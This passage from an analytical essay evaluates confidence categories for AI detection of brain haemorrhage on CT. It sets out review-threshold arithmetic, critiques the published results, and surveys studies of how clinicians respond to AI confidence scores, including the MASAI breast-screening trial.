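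To summarise the whole curve in one number, one ranks the $N$ answers from most to least trusted, computes the risk $R_k$ among the first $k$, and averages:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

A lower area under the risk–coverage curve is better. With three categories most answers are tied, so *ShiftGuard*'s version uses the risk expected if tied answers came in random order. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends this area as the main measure because it reflects the errors that go undetected. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* objects that a more accurate classifier gets a lower curve even if its confidence is no better at finding errors. The objection is correct, but a hospital choosing between two products cares about the errors that remain, whatever the reason. If it is choosing between two ways of checking a product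 it already has, the objection doesn't apply because accuracy is the same for both.

A hospital would most like to see that last comparison for EMM and altered images, but the published results don't allow it. Fang and colleagues report error detection and accuracy by category, while Le and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores. Le and colleagues also report AUC, but it measures how well the scores separate patients with the disease from those without it, not right answers from wrong ones. The two studies also use different primary models. The hospital therefore can't infer from DualTTA's lower ECE that it would catch more of the commercial product's missed bleeds, or from EMM's success at catching some of them that its colours would make good probabilities.

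A fair test would run both methods on the same product and the same scans, use half of the scans to assign probabilities to each method's outputs, and report ECE and error AUROC on the other half. Seven researchers worked on both studies, so the comparison should be feasible.

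## Whether confidence categories improve what clinicians do

A confidence category helps patients only if it changes what a clinician does. EMM's developers suggest an action for each category, though their accounts vary. Fang and colleagues advise radiologists to set a decreased-confidence answer aside and read the scan as usual. The Stanford HAI brief describes the three categories as prompts to proceed with certainty, take a closer look or seek a second opinion.

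"Certainty" is too strong a word for green answers, since about 3% of green "no haemorrhage" answers are missed bleeds at 15% prevalence. The advice for red answers also leaves unclear how much extra work they require. A radiologist has to read every head CT anyway, so responding to a red answer with her usual reading adds almost no work, whereas a second opinion takes up a colleague's time. Any time EMM saves has to come from reading the green scans faster.

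### When a second look is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $H$ the harm of acting on a wrong answer, and $C$ the cost of an extra review, measured in the same unit as the harm. Without a review, the expected harm is $pH$. If a review always finds the error, it replaces this harm with the cost $C$, so it is worthwhile when

$$pH>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H}$$

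Suppose a hospital would do up to 50 reviews to avoid one missed bleed, because the patient might go home and continue taking blood thinners. It should then review every "no haemorrhage" answer with more than a 1/50, or 2%, chance of being wrong. If it would do up to five reviews to avoid one false "haemorrhage", which might lead to a repeat scan and a night in hospital, it should review every "haemorrhage" answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

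With these invented values and the error rates estimated in the previous section, the hospital should review all yellow and red answers at 5%, 15% and 30% prevalence. The right action for green answers depends on the prevalence in the ward. The hospital can accept a green "no haemorrhage" at 5% prevalence, where about 0.9% are wrong, but not at 15% or 30%, where about 2.9% and 6.7% are. It should review a green "haemorrhage" at 5% prevalence, where about 34% are wrong, but can accept one at 15% or 30%, where about 13% and 6% are.

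People will disagree about the 50 and the five, but a hospital that avoids choosing such numbers still weighs errors against reviews when it decides which answers to review. At 30% prevalence, about 20% of yellow "no haemorrhage" answers are wrong, so a hospital that reviews only the red ones is treating a missed bleed as less bad than five reviews. Few emergency departments would agree to that if asked directly, even though the missed bleeds are mostly small.

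### EMM's gains and false alarms

For the red answers, Fang and colleagues compared the rate of false alarms with the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists corrected every wrong answer. They didn't assign values to the two kinds of harm. The last two columns of the table convert both percentages into counts, using the product's sensitivity and specificity on the Stanford scans.

| Product's answer and prevalence | Relative accuracy gain | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 scans | False alarms per 10,000 scans |
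|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Haemorrhage", 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | about 84 | 89 |
| "Haemorrhage", 15% | 11% | 0.45% | about 98 | 45 |
| "Haemorrhage", 5% | 38% | 0.14% | about 113 | 14 |
| "No haemorrhage", 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | about 229 | 110 |
| "No haemorrhage", 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | about 115 | 130 |
| "No haemorrhage", 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | about 37 | 140 |

The conversion is necessary because the gain refers only to scans that got the answer in question, while the false-alarm rates, as noted earlier, seem to be shares of all scans. At 5% prevalence, the product returns "haemorrhage" for about 653 of 10,000 scans and is correct for about 46% of them. A relative gain of 38% raises this to 63%, correcting about 113 errors.

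For positive answers at 30% prevalence, there are nearly as many false alarms as corrected errors, although the gain looks about five times as large as the false-alarm rate. Reviewing these answers is still worthwhile if a false "haemorrhage" does more harm than about two reviews, which seems likely. At 5% prevalence, there are about eight corrected errors for every false alarm.

The preprint's wording on negative answers doesn't match its numbers. Fang and colleagues report a net benefit only at 30% prevalence, and explain that the false alarms at 15% and 5% "did not exceed" the accuracy gains. But at 5%, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% and the gain was 0.41%. They probably meant that the gains did not exceed the false alarms, but that is wrong at 15%, where the gain is 1.4% and the false-alarm rate is 1.3%.

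Stanford HAI's later brief concludes that false alarms on negative answers often outweigh the improvements at low prevalence. The counts make this doubtful. At 5% prevalence, radiologists would review about 177 red "no haemorrhage" answers and could find 37 missed bleeds, roughly one for every five reviews. This is worthwhile unless five reviews do more harm than one missed bleed. The brief's conclusion follows only if one compares the percentages directly, which ignores their different denominators and treats an unnecessary review as being as harmful as a missed bleed.

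### Reviews that fail

All these gains assume that radiologists correct every error in the red category. This is untested, because no radiologist used the categories in the study, and probably too optimistic. In the Swedish comparison of commercial products described earlier, the first radiologist found only about 60% to 67% of the bleeds that Aidoc's product or the anonymous product B had missed. If radiologists did equally well on EMM's red answers, they would find 22 to 25 of the 37 missed bleeds. A red signal might make them look harder and find more, but nobody has measured this.

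The baseline is also unrealistic. Fang and colleagues compare the product alone with the product plus a perfect reviewer, but in a hospital a radiologist reads every scan whether or not EMM flags it, and would have found many of the 37 bleeds without the flag. The relevant comparison is between radiologists who see only the product's answer and radiologists who also see its confidence category.

Second looks can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports how inexperienced doctors revised their diagnoses after seeing an AI's result. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Their first diagnoses were right for 87.5% of patients, so they corrected about a third of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned 1.7% of their right ones.

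The threshold rule can include both problems. If a review finds an existing error with probability $r$ and overturns a right answer with probability $s$, which causes harm $H'$, it is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,H>C+(1-p)\,s\,H'$$

A green "no haemorrhage" at 15% prevalence has a 2.9% chance of being wrong. A perfect review would prevent harm equivalent to the burden of 0.029 × 50 = 1.45 reviews, so the hospital should do it. With $r$ = 60%, $s$ = 1.7% and $H'$ = 5, the benefit falls to 0.87 and the burden rises from 1 to 1.08, so the hospital should accept the answer without review. A red "no haemorrhage" is wrong nearly half the time at this prevalence, so reviewing it remains clearly worthwhile.

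### What readers do when they see a confidence score

According to Stanford HAI, physicians are more likely to use an AI's output when it comes with clear confidence information. Experiments with real readers suggest that low confidence changes their behaviour more than high confidence does.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's label, then with its probabilities as well, and finally with two versions that also marked the suspected tumour. Each stage had ten images. The researchers counted a top probability of at least 90% as high confidence and anything below as low.

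| Compared with a label and no score | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Time per image | about 50% longer (p = 0.009) | about 5% shorter (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

Low scores made clinicians slower and less willing to agree, as a warning should. The abstract says that high scores substantially increased trust, but the table shows no significant increase.

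Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy. That conclusion rests on the last row, which is hard to believe as printed. It reports a drop of 8.7 points as insignificant and a drop of 1.5 points as significant, which would require the first estimate to be about 30 times as imprecise as the second. In the other rows, the two estimates are about equally precise. If the p-values in the last row had been swapped, its estimates would be about equally precise too, and the significant drop in accuracy would be for the low-confidence images.

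The design also allows other explanations. Images on which an AI is unsure are usually harder, so clinicians might have taken longer and disagreed more even without seeing a score. The stages came in a fixed order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign clinicians to two groups, show both the same images, and give the score to only one group.

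In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tested categories closer to EMM's with twenty radiologists and residents from seven Dutch centres. They showed them an AI's assessment of lung nodules with high, medium or low confidence and a predictive value beside each label. For nodules the AI called malignant, "high confidence" meant a 38% chance of cancer and "low confidence" meant 25%. For nodules it called benign, "high confidence" meant a more than 99% chance of being harmless. Putting the number next to the label prevents a radiologist from reading "high confidence" as "almost certainly cancer".

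Each participant assessed seven CT scans, first alone and then with the AI's results, giving 140 assessments in all. They changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82, mostly upwards. Everyone saw the confidence labels, so the study can't isolate their effect. Because all the patients had lung cancer, the study is also a poor test of whether the AI would cause unnecessary follow-up in healthy people.

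A study of radiology residents reading mammograms, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found a similar pattern. After seeing the AI's output, the residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no group that looked at the images twice without AI, so some of these changes could come from the second look alone. Still, in both studies the AI made readers surer of an answer more often than it led them to change it, which is useful if the answer is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

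### False reassurance

Clinicians often agree with an AI that is wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time. Showing them the AI's reasons made them more confident, and they then agreed with its wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time, although the increase could be due to chance. Not all of this agreement is over-reliance, since the clinicians would have made some of the same mistakes alone.

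A confidence score is supposed to make clinicians less likely to agree with an AI when it is wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how much the scores helped, because nobody judged the images without them. Half of the wrong classifications also had low uncertainty scores, which were themselves misleading. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 responses involved those scores.

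The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the AI uncertain. This generally lowered their confidence in wrong classifications with high uncertainty. For wrong classifications with low uncertainty, which correspond to EMM's green errors, the effect was mixed, and in four responses experts reported more confidence than before.

A little false reassurance could cancel EMM's benefit. By the earlier estimates, 117 of the bleeds that the product missed on the Stanford scans got a green signal and about 100 got a red one. If red signals led radiologists to find ten more of the 100, but green signals led them to overlook ten more of the 117, there would be no net gain. No study has measured either effect.

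Some evidence suggests that warnings could flag the cases where wrong AI advice misleads clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), reports that examiners wrongly changed their minds after wrong AI advice at a rate of 16.4%. They were less confident in these cases, and the AI's predictions were often unstable. Displaying this instability might have warned them, but the study didn't test that. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends confidence measurements for young pathologists but notes that their effect on training would need a dedicated long-term study.

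A hospital could reduce the risk by showing EMM's category only after the radiologist has recorded her own reading, much as Ewals and colleagues did with their AI's results. This would prevent her from skimming a scan because it is green, but the category would no longer save her any time. Alternatively, the hospital could show red signals and hide green ones. Radiologists would soon learn that a scan with no signal isn't red, but at least 95% of scans would have no signal, so a missing signal would reassure them less than a green one, which appears on about 55%.

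### How much attention the categories could save

The case for showing green is that radiologists have limited time and should spend it where errors are likely. Red answers make up about 3% to 5% of scans at the three prevalences. If each took 50% longer to read, as low-confidence images did in Rezaeian and colleagues' study, total reading time would rise by about 2%, which radiologists would offset by reading the green scans 4% faster.

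It is uncertain whether radiologists would read faster. Two studies of AI for detecting brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on MRI found opposite effects on reading time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut the mean reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and raised sensitivity from 88% to 97%. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, the junior radiologist's median reading time rose with AI assistance from 107 to 122 seconds, and the senior's rose from 89 to 103.

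Checking an AI's answer takes time, and a confidence category adds one more thing to look at. On a head CT, the time a green signal for haemorrhage can save is also limited, because the radiologist still has to look for strokes, tumours and fractures, which the signal does not cover.

### Breast screening with an AI score

The best evidence that an AI score can safely direct human attention comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to choose which mammograms need both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography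 Screening*).

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to The Hospitalist's account of an interim analysis, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, where cancer is much more common. This applies the threshold rule, since a second reading is most valuable where a missed cancer is most likely.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds after a negative result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial achieved its aim of ruling out that AI-supported screening is worse by more than a set margin. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the AI reduced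 interval cancers.

Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than the 73.8% achieved with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found 44% less reading work and 29% more detected cancers. The 44% reduction is close to the maximum for such a rule, because giving every mammogram a single reader would cut the work by 50%.

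These results support the idea behind confidence categories more than any particular way of producing them. The score came from the detection system itself, whereas EMM has to estimate confidence from outside the system. The radiologists also used the AI to help them find cancers, so the trial can't separate the benefit of routing from that of AI-assisted detection. The AI's help with detection may well account for most of the extra cancers found, since removing a second reader wouldn't by itself reveal more.

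At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A low score meant one reader instead of two, which is a much smaller step than accepting the AI's answer without a full reading. Where a single radiologist reads each head CT, there is no second reading to drop, but EMM could still send red scans to a colleague, which would increase the number of readings by about 3% to 5%. At a hospital where two radiologists read each head CT, green scans could go to only one of them, provided the second reading rarely finds a bleed that the product, the five checkers and the first radiologist have all missed.
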